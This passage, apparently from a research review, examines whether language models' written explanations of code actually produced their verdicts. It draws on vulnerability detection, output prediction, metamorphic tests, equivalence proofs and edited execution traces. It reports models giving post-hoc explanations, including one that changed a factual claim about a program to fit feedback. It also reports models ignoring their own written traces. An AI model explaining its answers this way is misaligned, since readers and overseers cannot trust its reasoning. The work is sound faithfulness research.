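The same reconstruction explains the one score that improved. When the prompt named the type of flaw, Claude 4 Sonnet's score rose from 51.5% to 57.8% after the rewrite, but it had started to flag nearly every program. It named the right cause in 41 vulnerable programs, up from 26, and wrongly flagged 49 safe programs, up from 25. Claims about a program's author can also lower the threshold for flagging code in this way, and the higher score is poor evidence that rewriting helped Claude reason.

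A combined score can also exaggerate the benefit of training. Lu and colleagues trained small models to write their reasoning as a graph, in which each step cites the earlier steps it depends on. They rewarded complete graphs whose conclusions matched the reference. On another set of real functions, half of them vulnerable, training raised Qwen3-8B's reasoning score from 53.9% to 71.0% under the general prompt. But the number of flaws it explained correctly rose only from 31 to 33 out of 57, while its false positives fell from 27 to 3. When the prompt named the type of flaw, correct explanations rose from 24 to 40. We don't know whether the verdict depends on the graph under either prompt, because the reward doesn't test for this.

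### Expert grades for output predictions

Output prediction gives graders a firmer standard because they can trace a short program themselves. In *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?*, Orvalho and Kwiatkowska (2025) had nine models predict the outputs of 479 LiveCodeBench programs and explain their answers. Experts labelled every explanation that came with a correct output, without knowing which model had written it. They gave each explanation three independent labels, then resolved their disagreements. An explanation counted as sound only if it correctly described how the program gets from the input to the output.

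| Model | Correct outputs | Share of these with flawed reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 38.6% | 55.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 32.6% | 50.0% |
| CodeGemma 7B | 33.2% | 44.7% |
| Granite Code 8B | 34.9% | 43.1% |
| SemCoder 7B | 48.0% | 16.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 62.6% | 10.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 50.5% | 3.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97.5% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 3 | 100.0% | 0.2% |

One program checks whether a string is the acronym of a list of words. Given the words "an" and "apple" and the string "a", it returns False because the first letters make "aa". Mistral correctly answered False but explained that "apple" does not begin with "a".

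Orvalho and Kwiatkowska call such answers guesses. The order of the text in the responses they print suggests, more specifically, that the flawed explanations were post-hoc. Mistral, CodeGemma, Granite Code and Llama 3.2 state the answer and then explain it, so the explanation can't have helped to produce the answer. SemCoder and Qwen2.5-Coder trace the program before answering. The four models that answer first have the four highest rates of flawed reasoning, although all six are of broadly similar size. But the paper prints only a few responses per model, and the models also differ in training. A model may also have worked out the right answer internally and described it badly, which would not be a guess.

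In its one printed example, GPT-5.2 also answered before explaining. The program computes the largest product of any group of numbers from the list [−4, −5, −4], which is 20. GPT-5.2 incorrectly answered 80, but its explanation correctly gave the product of all three numbers as −80 and stated that this did not raise the maximum.

### An explanation that changed to fit the feedback

When a model's output was wrong, Orvalho and Kwiatkowska told it so and asked it to try again, allowing up to five attempts. SemCoder and Mistral did not support this. Granite Code first answered True to the acronym question, explaining that the first letters were "a". The feedback that True was wrong left False as the only possible answer. The model then switched to False and explained that the first letters were "an".

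This is one of the study's clearest examples of a post-hoc explanation. The feedback determined the verdict without giving any information about the program, and Granite Code changed a factual claim about the program to match it. Yet the paper presents this response as an example of sound reasoning reached through feedback.

The paper's example from Llama 3.2 has a similar problem. The program counts the whole numbers covered by the ranges 1 to 3 and 5 to 8, and the right answer is 7. After an incorrect first attempt, Llama answered 7, but its explanation listed only 1 and 2 from the first range and four numbers from the second, for a total of 6. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska count this explanation as sound too.

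These mistakes suggest that even careful human graders can accept a flawed explanation when it ends in the right answer. They also affect the totals. Answers that became correct after feedback and were counted as sound make up 18.9% of Llama's correct outputs and 13.8% of Granite Code's. If all of those explanations were flawed, the rates in the table would rise to 74% and 57%.

### Rewrites without graded explanations

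The expert grades cover only the unedited programs. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska also applied five semantics-preserving edits to LiveCodeBench and CRUXEval programs, but scored those answers only on accuracy. The closest they come to comparing explanations before and after an edit is a single example. SemCoder correctly traced a function that builds a set called `arr`, and Qwen2.5-Coder did so after feedback. When the researchers renamed the set `eAJMfVcq`, neither model gave the right output or a sound explanation.

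They report that accuracy fell by up to 70 percentage points. The largest drops came from loop unrolling, which moves the last one or two passes of a loop into separate code after it. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 97.1% to 29.0% and Gemini 3's from 100% to 29.6%.

These figures probably overstate the harm. Many programs have no suitable loop to unroll, and the percentages appear to use the whole benchmark as their base, so a program without a rewritten version would count as a failure. Two strong models scored almost the same after unrolling, as we would expect if only about 30% of the programs had an unrolled version and both models solved nearly all of them. Renaming applies to almost every program, and GPT-5.2 gained 1.5 points after it. But missing versions can't explain everything, since Gemini 3 lost 31.9 points after renaming.

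The gains need similar caution. For another 36.5% of LiveCodeBench programs, SemCoder failed on the original but correctly predicted the output of at least one rewritten version. Each of the five edits produced up to two versions, so SemCoder had as many as ten extra attempts. The researchers don't report giving it ten more tries at the original.

### Errors that graders miss

Model graders can also make the same mistake as the model they are grading. Hu, Ahir and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning*, describe a function that removes an entry from a cache. It calls `cache_remove`, which only deletes the entry's key from an index, but an outdated comment beside the call says that it removes the entry itself. A few lines later, the function releases the entry and its name and then passes the name to a logging function, which is a use-after-free. The model correctly reported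 a use-after-free, but it relied on the comment and attributed the bug to the first line that used the entry after `cache_remove`. A second model, acting as grader, also relied on the comment and accepted the explanation.

Recent models still often give wrong explanations. Two security experts read the free-text answers of GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemma 4 26B and Claude Sonnet 5 on 64 functions with a use-after-free and their patched versions. The models gave the right verdict 46% to 60% of the time but named the correct type of flaw in only 3% to 16% of the vulnerable functions. Between 19% and 34% of answers relied on claims that nobody could verify from the code shown, such as claims about what an unseen function does.

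In the detailed results, Sonnet 5 cited outside knowledge, such as a known vulnerability, in 44% of its answers, and 61% of those citations were wrong. The other three models hardly ever cited any. The abstract's statement that about 60% of correct verdicts came with fabricated or unverifiable claims is broader than these results support.

Hu and colleagues built a system called VERA to make such errors easier to find. The model fills in a structured record instead of writing free text. In it, the model lists the relevant variables and memory operations, traces how each operation changes the state of the memory along each path, identifies the types of flaw present, and gives a verdict. Ordinary software then performs most of the checks, such as confirming that each listed operation exists in the code and that the verdict agrees with the flaws listed. Language models check the remaining points,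 such as unsupported assumptions, but unreliably.

In the main experiment, a model grader reading free-text explanations found no error in 86.8% of the cases where VERA's software checks had flagged one. The comparison is indirect because, according to the paper, VERA checked structured records, which the models wrote in response to a different prompt. A mistake in the record may not appear in the free text. People also did not confirm VERA's flags on these records.

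A comparison between two ways of instructing the same grader avoids the first problem, because both graded free-text answers. GPT-4.1 either judged each explanation as a whole or worked through VERA's list of possible errors. The table shows how often it reported three of them, with VERA's rate for the structured records alongside:

| Error | GPT-4.1, whole explanation | GPT-4.1, list of errors | VERA, structured record |
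|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong or missing variables and operations | 4% | 29% | 59% |
| Steps missing from the trace | 10% | 76% | 26% |
| Verdict inconsistent with the reasoning | 0% | 0% | 65% |

A grader's instructions can therefore change the apparent rate of missing steps from 10% to 76%. Lu and colleagues' grader had an easier task because it could compare each explanation with a reference account of the flaw. It could still have accepted an explanation that named the right cause but described an impossible path to it.

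Hu and colleagues also tested the checks by damaging structured records. VERA caught every wrongly ordered change of state, while GPT-4.1 caught at most half, and in some types of vulnerability none. VERA was weaker on missing variables and operations, catching 53% to 68%. The test favours VERA because they designed the damage around the errors it checks for, although they found that errors in ordinary records fell into the same categories.

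VERA found flaws about equally often in records with correct and incorrect verdicts. Wrong changes of state, for example, appeared in 39% of both. If the written reasoning determined the verdict, serious errors in it should make the verdict wrong more often. The result suggests that the verdicts often did not depend on the recorded steps, but there are two other possible explanations. Some flagged errors may be bookkeeping slips that don't affect the conclusion. And if verdicts on these pairs are close to chance, as they were in the human review, even a model that follows its reasoning faithfully will show little relation between the quality of that reasoning and the correctness of its verdict. Correcting a flagged step and asking the model for a new verdict would help separate these explanations.

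## Edits that ought to change the explanation

Most of the edits in the previous sections leave a program's behaviour alone, and a model that ignored the code entirely would pass every test built on them. Planted bugs and pairs of vulnerable and patched functions guard against this for verdicts. Explanations need the same safeguard, so a full test has two requirements:

- After a semantics-preserving edit, the explanation should keep its substance, although names and line numbers may change.
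- After a semantics-altering edit, the explanation should change to match the new behaviour.

Software testers call such rules metamorphic relations. They specify how the outputs for two related inputs should compare, so a tester doesn't need to know the right output for either. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) gives examples of both kinds for language models. Paraphrasing an input should leave the output the same, while swapping two entities in an asymmetrical relation should reverse the relation the model predicts.

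### One buggy function under both requirements

A heap is a list that keeps its smallest element first. This function should return that element, but the index −1 picks the last one:

```python
def get_min(self):
    if not self.heap:
        return None
    return self.heap[-1]
```

Suppose a function should return the smallest element of a heap but reads index −1 instead of 0, so for [1, 3, 2] it returns 2 instead of 1. A model explains that the function returns the smallest element, and repeats this after a researcher renames `heap` to `items`. Renaming should not change the explanation. The researcher then fixes the function by changing −1 to 0, and the model gives the same explanation again. The explanation is now true, but the model would have given it whichever index the code contained.

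A model could also fail in the opposite way, by blaming the index in the original function but the `if` line after the renaming. Its explanation would probably change after the fix too, and so would that of a model that picked a line to blame at random. Both would then pass a test that checked only whether the explanation changed.

GPT-4 gave the same description of `get_min` with either index. In *Using Mutation-Analysis to Examine an LLM's Ability to Summarize Code*, Khatib, Vasilescu and colleagues (2026) made 150 behaviour-changing edits to 50 human-written Python programs and asked GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 for a plain-English explanation before and after each edit. A model succeeded if a person could identify the edit by comparing its two explanations. GPT-4 succeeded on 49.3% of the edits and GPT-5.2 on 85.3%. On a separate set of programs, GPT-4's rate fell from 76.5% for single functions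 to 17.3% for multi-threaded programs.

Some failures were harmless because the explanation was too general to mention the edited line and so remained true. In others, the explanation described code that was no longer there. For example, after the researchers deleted a line that advanced an index in a merge sort, GPT-4 still wrote that the index advances. Both kinds count as failures, so the success rates understate how often the explanations were true.

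GPT-5.2 called the edited code wrong in more than 48% of its successes. Khatib and colleagues suggest that the model may have been detecting departures from standard algorithms, which would help less with unfamiliar code.

A cue that makes a model look stable can also stop it from responding to real changes. *Small Edits, Big Consequences* (2025) tested six models on programming problems with edited statements. After heavy deletions that left a familiar name in the statement, 85% of solutions still passed. But when a changed word reversed the meaning, the models adapted only 54% of the time.

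### How MetaReJ combines the two requirements

Nguyen Tung, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Incorrect LLM Explanations for Automated Program Repair*, built both requirements into a detector called MetaReJ. It checks repair systems, in which a language model writes a patch for a buggy program and explains the bug. MetaReJ works in four steps:

1. It edits the buggy program, using 40 kinds of preserving edit, such as turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop, and 20 kinds of altering edit, such as deleting a statement or replacing `<` with `<=`.
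2. It runs the available tests. A program with preserving edits must fail the same tests as the original, and one with altering edits must fail different tests. MetaReJ discards the rest.
3. It shows the model its original patch and asks how to fix each edited program.
4. It asks the same model whether each new explanation applies to the original program. The model can answer yes, no or not sure.

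The model should answer yes for preserving edits, because the bug is the same, and no for altering ones. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) warns that many publicly shared "preserving" edits change behaviour, which is why the tests in step 2 matter. As printed, one entry in MetaReJ's own list does this by turning `x<y` into `!(y>=x)`, which means `y<x`.

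MetaReJ uses five edited programs of each kind. Each answer that breaks a requirement counts as 1, and each "not sure" counts as 0.5. The violation score is the total divided by ten. Suppose the model rejects three explanations it should accept, is unsure about a fourth, and accepts two it should reject. The score is then (3 + 0.5 + 2) / 10 = 0.55, which is above 0.5, so MetaReJ flags the original explanation.

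One of the bugs is in a Java function that returns stored text. When the text is in a single segment, the function returns it without checking whether it is null. The repair system ReInFix identified the missing check. Another system, ThinkRepair, attributed the bug to returning the segment at all, and its incorrect patch still passed every available test. When MetaReJ rewrote the function as nested `if` statements, ThinkRepair gave the same explanation, then answered that this explanation did not apply to the original. It also accepted an explanation it had written for an altered version. ReInFix answered as expected both times.

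### Contradictions without a reference answer

If a model accepts a fix for an edited program and then rejects it for the original, which has the same bug, at least one of those answers is wrong. MetaReJ can detect this contradiction even when the bug hasn't been identified. The contradiction doesn't show which answer is wrong, so it is only statistical evidence about whether the original explanation is correct. Two annotators labelled 1,756 explanations, with a third settling disagreements, and found 69.3% of them incorrect. The average violation score was 0.73 for incorrect explanations and 0.10 for correct ones.

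The inference is weaker for altering edits, because the altered program usually still contains the original bug. In the Java example, the altering edit changed a comparison elsewhere and left the null check missing. A complete explanation of how to fix that version would also partly apply to the original.

The table below shows the detection results for the three repair systems. The last two columns give the correlation between flags and labels, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The percentages for flagged and unflagged explanations follow from the published detection and false-alarm rates.

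| System | Incorrect overall | Incorrect among flagged | Incorrect among unflagged | Share of incorrect ones flagged | Correlation, MetaReJ | Correlation, best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThinkRepair | 87.5% | 96% | 72% | 72% | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| ReInFix | 57.1% | 88% | 42% | 50% | 0.43 | 0.17 |
| MORepair | 70.7% | 86% | 50% | 70% | 0.39 | 0.09 |

A flag is therefore informative, but the lack of one is little reassurance. The paper gives 91% for MORepair's flagged explanations, but its other figures imply 86%.

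One baseline, SelfCheckGPT, gives the model the original question several times and checks whether its responses disagree. It caught only 9% to 38% of the incorrect explanations, fewer than editing the program did. This suggests that the model often repeats a wrong explanation when given the same question again.

Removing either half of MetaReJ shows why a test needs both requirements. With preserving edits alone, it caught only 11% to 31% of incorrect explanations. With altering edits alone, it caught at least 77% but also flagged 55% to 91% of correct ones, perhaps because many altered programs still contain the original bug. The choice of edited programs matters too. MetaReJ groups similar candidates and takes one from each group. When the researchers chose candidates at random instead, ThinkRepair's correlation fell from 0.34 to 0.04.

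### When a wrong explanation survives

MetaReJ misses explanations that are consistently wrong. In a function that generates random strings, the real bug was a missing check on an array of allowed characters. ThinkRepair attributed the bug to the condition `start == 0 && end == 0`, with `||` as the correct operator. It gave the same explanation for an equivalent version of the function and classified it as applicable to the original. For a version without that condition, it gave a different explanation and classified that one as not applicable to the original. Both answers met MetaReJ's requirements, so the mistake was not flagged.

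The explanation may still be faithful, since ThinkRepair could have written its patch because it misread the condition.

The prompts that Nguyen Tung and colleagues print also show the model its patch but not its original explanation, so two different explanations of the same patch would receive the same score. In effect, MetaReJ measures whether the model's account of the bug is stable and uses that to judge whether the original explanation was right. The new explanations are also post-hoc, because the prompt tells the model to defend a repair it has already made. The three systems use CodeLlama 13B and GPT-4o, which are old, and newer models might contradict themselves less.

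### Verdict and diagnosis in SCRBench

A more direct approach is to ask the model which edit changed the program's behaviour. In *SCRBench*, Saghatchian, Mahzoun and colleagues (2026) applied one to five edits to short Python functions, with at most one edit altering behaviour. Tests had to keep passing after the edits that preserved behaviour, and at least one had to fail after the edit that altered it. Five models judged whether the two versions were equivalent in 4,500 pairs, half of which were. For the 2,250 non-equivalent pairs, the researchers used a separate prompt to tell the models that exactly one edit had changed the behaviour and ask them to pick it from a list of nine.

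One function checks whether `x > y` for every pair of numbers from two lists. The researchers changed this to `x < y`, which alters the behaviour, and then rewrote that as the equivalent `y > x`. They also added dead code. A model could correctly report that the final version gives different results but attribute the difference to the harmless swap of `x` and `y`.

| Model | Right verdict, all pairs | Right diagnosis, non-equivalent pairs | Right verdict with wrong diagnosis, at least |
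|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 99.7% | 93.5% | 5.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 98.2% | 97.1% | 0% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 94.7% | 54.4% | 35.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.9% | 22.7% | 13.2% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 55.5% | 61.1% | 38.3% |

The last column corrects for the two scores covering different pairs. Half the pairs were non-equivalent, so Mistral's 94.7% accuracy across all pairs means that it judged at least 89.4% of the non-equivalent ones correctly. It correctly diagnosed only 54.4% of the non-equivalent pairs, which leaves at least 35.0% with a right verdict and a wrong diagnosis. A model can also score well on non-equivalent pairs just by favoring that verdict. GPT-4.1-nano called almost everything non-equivalent, so it was right on 99.3% of non-equivalent pairs but only 11.6% of equivalent ones.

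These gaps suggest that many verdicts did not come from identifying the edit that mattered. A model can soundly conclude that two programs aren't equivalent without identifying that edit, if it runs both on the same input and gets different outputs. But it can also reach the right verdict just because the programs look different.

Written reasoning improved the diagnosis far more than the verdict. When Qwen3-235B answered directly, it gave the right verdict on 88.0% of pairs and the right diagnosis on 43.5%. With a chain of thought, the scores rose to 99.6% and 93.5%. Extra edits also hurt the diagnosis more than the verdict. When the number of edits rose from one to five, Mistral's diagnosis score fell from 94.0% to 34.9% and its verdict score fell from 98.9% to 91.9%.

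Saghatchian and colleagues also asked models to list all the edits in order, and the best model got 39.3% right. This score probably understates what the models could work out. The name of an inserted dead variable depends on a hash of the program at that point, so two orders can produce programs that differ only in that name. The prompt doesn't describe the hash, so a model can only guess which order was used.

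### Equivalence proofs that software can check

A correct diagnosis still leaves the rest of the argument unchecked. Wang, Miltner and Chen (2026), in *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs*, had models write the whole argument as a proof. Each step relates two program fragments:

*C* ~ *D* : *Φ* ⇒ *Φ′*

This means that if *C* and *D* start in states that satisfy the relation *Φ*, either both run forever or both finish in states that satisfy *Φ′*. For example, let *C* add 1 to *x*, let *D* add 2 to *y*, and let both relations be *y* = 2*x*. The step is valid because *y* + 2 = 2(*x* + 1) whenever *y* = 2*x*.

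The model chooses the fragments and relations, then joins the steps. The relation that holds after one pair of fragments must imply the one the next pair needs. Ordinary software checks that the proof follows the rules, and cvc5, an automatic solver, checks the implications. The model may also leave a step as an assumption for cvc5 to test.

In one example, two programs draw the Mandelbrot set with a loop that repeatedly updates two values, *x* and *y*, for each pixel. The original program resets them at the end of a pixel, while the optimized program resets them at the start of the next. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly judged the programs equivalent, but in its ordinary explanation it wrongly claimed that *x* and *y* have the same values in both programs whenever the outer loop begins a pass. The values can differ between the two resets. In one run, they were (0, 0) in the original and (5, 0)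 in the optimized version. When Opus wrote a formal proof, it treated the period between the resets as a separate case, and the proof passed.

Five models attempted 200 pairs in two small languages with unfamiliar symbols. One of the languages also inverted the conditions of loops and branches. The table gives the models' results without feedback from the checker. For accepted proofs, the last column gives the share of program statements left to assumptions.

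| Model | Right verdict in ordinary prose | Accepted proof | Left to assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 100% | 94% | 16.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91% | 54.5% | 29.9% |
| GLM-5.3 | 86.5% | 53% | 77.4% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 78.5% | 40.5% | 93.9% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 97% | 40% | 94.1% |

In 377 of 1,000 cases, a model gave the right verdict but no acceptable proof. Those verdicts weren't necessarily guesses, because many of the rejected proofs were malformed, including some of Opus's 58 malformed first responses. Feedback raised Opus's acceptance rate to 97.5%. High verdict scores are easy to reach, because every pair was equivalent and a model that always output "equivalent" would score 100%.

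Acceptance can also overstate how much a model contributed. In 50 of its 80 accepted proofs, Qwen derived nothing about any statement and left all the work to the solver, cvc5. The solver's checks are themselves limited to bounded integers and a bounded number of loop passes.

Within those limits, an accepted proof shows that the argument is valid, but not that the argument produced the verdict. Wang and colleagues asked for verdicts and proofs separately, and the proof prompt stated the conclusion to prove. Every proof was therefore post hoc, and Opus's valid proof for the Mandelbrot loop can't have produced the verdict Opus gave in a different response. This distinction doesn't matter to a programmer who only needs to know whether a rewrite is safe, but a researcher who wants to know what produced a verdict has to edit the written steps, for example by changing a variable's value in an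 execution trace.

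## Edited execution traces

In output prediction, an execution trace is the counterpart of a checkable proof. A researcher can change one variable's value in the trace and calculate exactly which return value follows from the edit. Somov and colleagues edited traces of CRUXEval's short functions this way to test whether a model takes its answer from the trace it has written or works it out from the code.

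### One changed value

One of their examples is this function, called as `f(3)`:

```python
def f(x):
    y = x + 1
    return y * 2
```

The model first writes a trace and then an answer. Each entry in the trace shows the variables just before the numbered line runs:

```
line 2:
x = 3
line 3:
x = 3
y = 4
Final Answer: 8
```

The researchers then change `y = 4` to `y = 7` and put the edited trace back at the start of the model's reply. The inserted text ends with "Final Answer:", so the model can only add a return value. It answers 14 if it doubles the `y` from the trace, or 8 if it reruns the whole function from the code.

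Two scores summarize the results. Let *m* be the model's trace, *a* its answer, and *C*(*m*) the return value that follows from the trace. Let *m′* be the edited trace and *a′* the answer the model gives after it. Over *N* programs,

- agreement before the edit = (number of programs with *C*(*m*) = *a*) / *N*
- agreement before and after = (number of programs with *C*(*m*) = *a* and *C*(*m′*) = *a′*) / *N*

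In the example, *C*(*m*) is 8 and *C*(*m′*) is 14, so the program counts towards the second score only if the model answers 8 the first time and 14 the second. The first score alone is weak evidence that the model used its trace, because the model could have worked out both the trace and the answer from the code. The gap between the scores is the share of programs on which the answer matched the model's own trace but not the edited one.

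The second score treats all failures alike. After the edit, an answer of 8 suggests that the model went back to the code, while an answer of 21 suggests that it used the 7 and multiplied wrongly. Counting these two failures separately would make the gap much easier to interpret.

Somov and colleagues treat a model as faithful only if the program affects the answer entirely through the trace. That can't strictly hold here, because the trace gives the value of `y` but not the instruction to double it, so even a model that follows the trace has to read `return y * 2`. The test checks whether the model also reruns `y = x + 1`.

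### Larger Qwen models, larger gaps

The researchers tested 12 open models and removed randomness from their answers, so chance should matter less here than in most of the earlier experiments. The table gives the CRUXEval results for eight of them, with accuracy on the unedited programs:

| Model | Accuracy | Agreement before the edit | Agreement before and after | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 1.7B | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
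| Qwen-3 4B | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| Qwen-3 8B | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Qwen-3 32B | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| Qwen-3 235B | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.15 | 0.59 |
| Falcon-3 7B | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.17 |

Qwen-3 235B was the most accurate model, and its answers matched its own traces most often. But in the cases where they matched, its answer matched the edited trace only 20% of the time (0.15 / 0.74), compared with 72% for Llama-3.1 70B.

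Somov and colleagues suggest that capable code models compute the answer directly from the function, which would explain the Qwen results. A model that can work out `f(3)` without writing anything down doesn't need the trace, and larger Qwen models can do this for more programs. But part of the widening follows from how the gap is calculated. The gap can't exceed the first score, so Qwen-3 1.7B could not have had a gap above 0.26, however often it ignored the edits.

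The second score avoids that problem. In the Qwen family, it rises from 0.13 to 0.30 and then falls to 0.15 as the models get larger. The smallest models may often fail to follow the trace because they can't do the last calculation, and the largest because they can reach the answer another way. Similarly, in the models that Lanham and colleagues tested earlier, dependence on the chain of thought rose up to 13 billion parameters, according to *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, and fell above that size.

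Size alone doesn't cause the decline, since in the Llama family the second score rises from 0.14 for the 3B model to 0.43 for the 70B model. Llama-3.1 70B and Qwen-3 8B were about equally accurate on the unedited programs, but the Llama model followed the trace both before and after the edit much more often. Differences in training may explain this, but nobody has tested which ones.

### False edits and corrections

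The change from 4 to 7 introduces an error into a correct trace. When the model's trace was wrong, the researchers replaced it with the correct one. In their example, a function converts a string to capitals and adds an exclamation mark. For the input `'hi'`, the model's trace skipped the capitalization and recorded `out = 'hi'`, and the model answered `'hi!'`. The corrected trace has `out = 'HI'`, so the answer should become `'HI!'`.

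When a false edit makes the trace conflict with the code, the model's answer shows which one it followed. A corrected trace matches the code, so a model that switches to `'HI!'` may have read the new value from the trace, or it may have worked out the answer from the code once its own mistake was removed.

The score combines corrections and false edits. A better model writes more correct traces, so it receives more false edits, which could explain much of the decline in the score among larger Qwen models. Counting only the answers after the edit, Qwen-3 8B agreed with the trace on 35% of programs and Qwen-3 235B on about 16%. With accuracy as a rough estimate of the share of correct traces, the smaller model would score 35% and the larger one 19% if both followed 65% of corrections and no false edits.

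The mix alone doesn't explain the fall in the combined score. Somov and colleagues also describe the false edits separately, and the 14B and 32B Qwen models followed these least often, far less than smaller Llama and Falcon models did. Reporting each model's two rates side by side would show how much of the fall comes from each source.

In the paper's other tasks, models were generally easier to mislead than to correct. The pattern was clearest when models filled in a rubric for a chemistry answer and then graded it. It was weaker in fact-checking, and it varied between models when they checked claims against tables. The researchers take this as evidence that models respond differently depending on the direction of an edit.

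The comparison has a selection problem, though, because the false edits are made to questions the model got right and the corrections to questions it got wrong. The second group is probably harder, and a model may fail to use a corrected step because it can't do the next one. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, measured how much such selection can matter. They tested GLM-5.3 on 1,000 arithmetic problems and, separately, on a version of each with one intermediate value changed. It solved 50.7% of the changed versions overall, but 58.1% of those whose original it had solved. That implies about 43% for the rest, a difference of about 15 points for the same kind of edit.

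Pan and Pan also give an exact formula for the error that comes from scoring only the first group. Let *R* be 1 if the model solved the original and 0 otherwise, and let *E* be 1 if it solved the changed version and 0 otherwise. Then

score on solved problems − score on all problems = Cov(*E*, *R*) / P(*R* = 1)

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive when the two successes tend to occur together. For GLM-5.3 the difference is 7.4 points. It would be zero only if success on the changed versions were unrelated to success on the originals. Differences in the number of arithmetic operations accounted for about two-fifths of it.

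Pan and Pan edited the problems, not the model's written steps, so their figures can't be subtracted from those of Somov and colleagues. But the remedy they recommend, scoring every question, would also work for traces. A researcher could give the model the true trace of every program, then the same trace with one false value, even if the model had traced that program incorrectly by itself.

### Instructions, training and a tool

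Somov and colleagues tried three ways to make models follow the edited trace. The simplest was a stronger prompt. In one version, they told the model that the trace might have been altered and that it should follow the trace in any conflict. In another, they called the trace "THE ULTIMATE TRUTH" and said that only compliance with it counted. Neither helped much. Qwen-3 8B stayed at 0.30 under both prompts, and Llama-3.1 8B rose from 0.22 to 0.25. Qwen-3 1.7B got worse, falling from 0.13 to 0.07.

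They also tried preference training, which shows a model pairs of answers and adjusts it to favour one answer in each pair. The favoured answer followed the edited trace, and the other kept to the original result. This raised Qwen-3 8B's rate of agreement both before and after the edit from 0.30 to 0.37, with nearly the same result across three training runs. But agreement before the edit also rose, from 0.55 to 0.60, so the gap shrank only from 0.25 to 0.23. Accuracy on the unedited programs rose by 13 points. Practice at following false values is unlikely to have caused that, so some of the improvement probably came from practice with the task or its strict output format.

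Llama-3.1 8B rose further, from 0.22 to 0.34, but with a standard deviation of 0.14 across the three runs. Somov and colleagues attribute this variation mainly to the model's difficulty following the output format consistently, which meant the scoring software occasionally couldn't read its answers.

Whether this training is desirable depends on the developer's goal. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) describes training with the opposite aim, rewarding a model for reaching the correct answer from a partly corrupted chain of thought. For the edited trace of `f(3)`, that method would reward the answer 8, while the preference training would reward 14.

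The third remedy nearly closed the gap. The model still wrote a trace, but it had to pass the trace to a software tool that returned the result, and was told not to calculate the return value itself. After an edit, the model counted as faithful if the tool's result matched the edited trace. The gap shrank most for the Qwen models. The smallest Llama model failed at the task.

A model can succeed in this version by copying the trace it is given, without multiplying 7 by 2 or even noticing what the trace says about `y`. The result shows that models can usually transcribe an edited trace, which is a much weaker ability than reasoning from one. Having software calculate the answer from the trace is still useful in practice, because a programmer who corrects a line knows that the calculation will use the correction.

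Accuracy also fell with the tool, from an average of 0.40 to 0.30 across the 12 models and from 0.71 to 0.58 for Qwen-3 235B. This drop may be better evidence than the closed gap about how models answer without the tool. The tool depends on the trace, so a model that loses correct answers when it has to use the tool may have been getting some of them right despite a faulty trace. Copying errors could also have caused the drop, because the model had to write the whole trace on one line with special codes for the line breaks.

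Somov and colleagues give two explanations that are hard to reconcile. They say the tool results on CRUXEval confirm "active bypass rather than computational inability", meaning that the models could have used the trace but worked from the code instead. In the paper's conclusion, they call the gap across all tasks "largely computational", meaning that models struggled to work out what the edited steps implied. Each explanation could be true of different tasks, since adding up a rubric differs from finishing a short function. But the tool results can't show which is correct, because the tool both does the calculation for the model and prevents it from answering from the code. The gap should therefore close under either explanation.

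Hiding part of the program would show whether the model is bypassing the trace or failing at the calculation. Suppose the model is given only `return y * 2` and the edited trace. If it answers 14, but answers 8 when given the whole function, it can do the calculation and is bypassing the trace. If it fails in both cases, it is failing at the calculation. CRUXEval suits this test because the last step is often short.

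### Was the model right to ignore the edit?

The code returns 8. The user asked what the function returns, and the visible code contradicts the trace's `y = 7`. A careful programmer given this trace would reject the false value, so a model that answers 8 may be correcting an error.

Robustness researchers count such recoveries as successes, so they would have seen the larger Qwen models' low scores on false edits as a good result. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) planted errors and irrelevant text in the reasoning of nine models. The models usually still reached the right answer, and larger ones did so more reliably. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) measures how often models recover from errors planted in their partial solutions.

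The objection justifies the answer but doesn't show that the answer depends on the trace. Doubling 7 doesn't give 8, so the model must have reached its answer another way, without needing the written value. This matters to anyone who reads the trace as an explanation, because the verdict doesn't follow from a `y` of 7. A programmer who changes a line of the trace can't assume that the answer will change.

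But a step that wasn't needed may still have been used. With the original trace, the model may have read `y = 4` and doubled it, and used the code only when the edited trace contained a 7 that didn't fit. In *Schrödinger’s CoT*, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) found signs of such switching in GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model, as it added three-digit numbers in steps. When they changed the final sum just before the model had to copy it, the model gave the original sum about half the time.

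Kang and colleagues also changed an intermediate sum inside the network by replacing the model's internal representation of a number, leaving the text alone. Changes in the middle layers usually carried through to the next result, while changes in earlier or later layers mostly didn't. The researchers infer that the model can detect a faulty step in its early layers and then stop relying on it. If Qwen-3 does the same with traces, the low scores reflect how it handles a damaged trace and may understate how much it uses an intact one.

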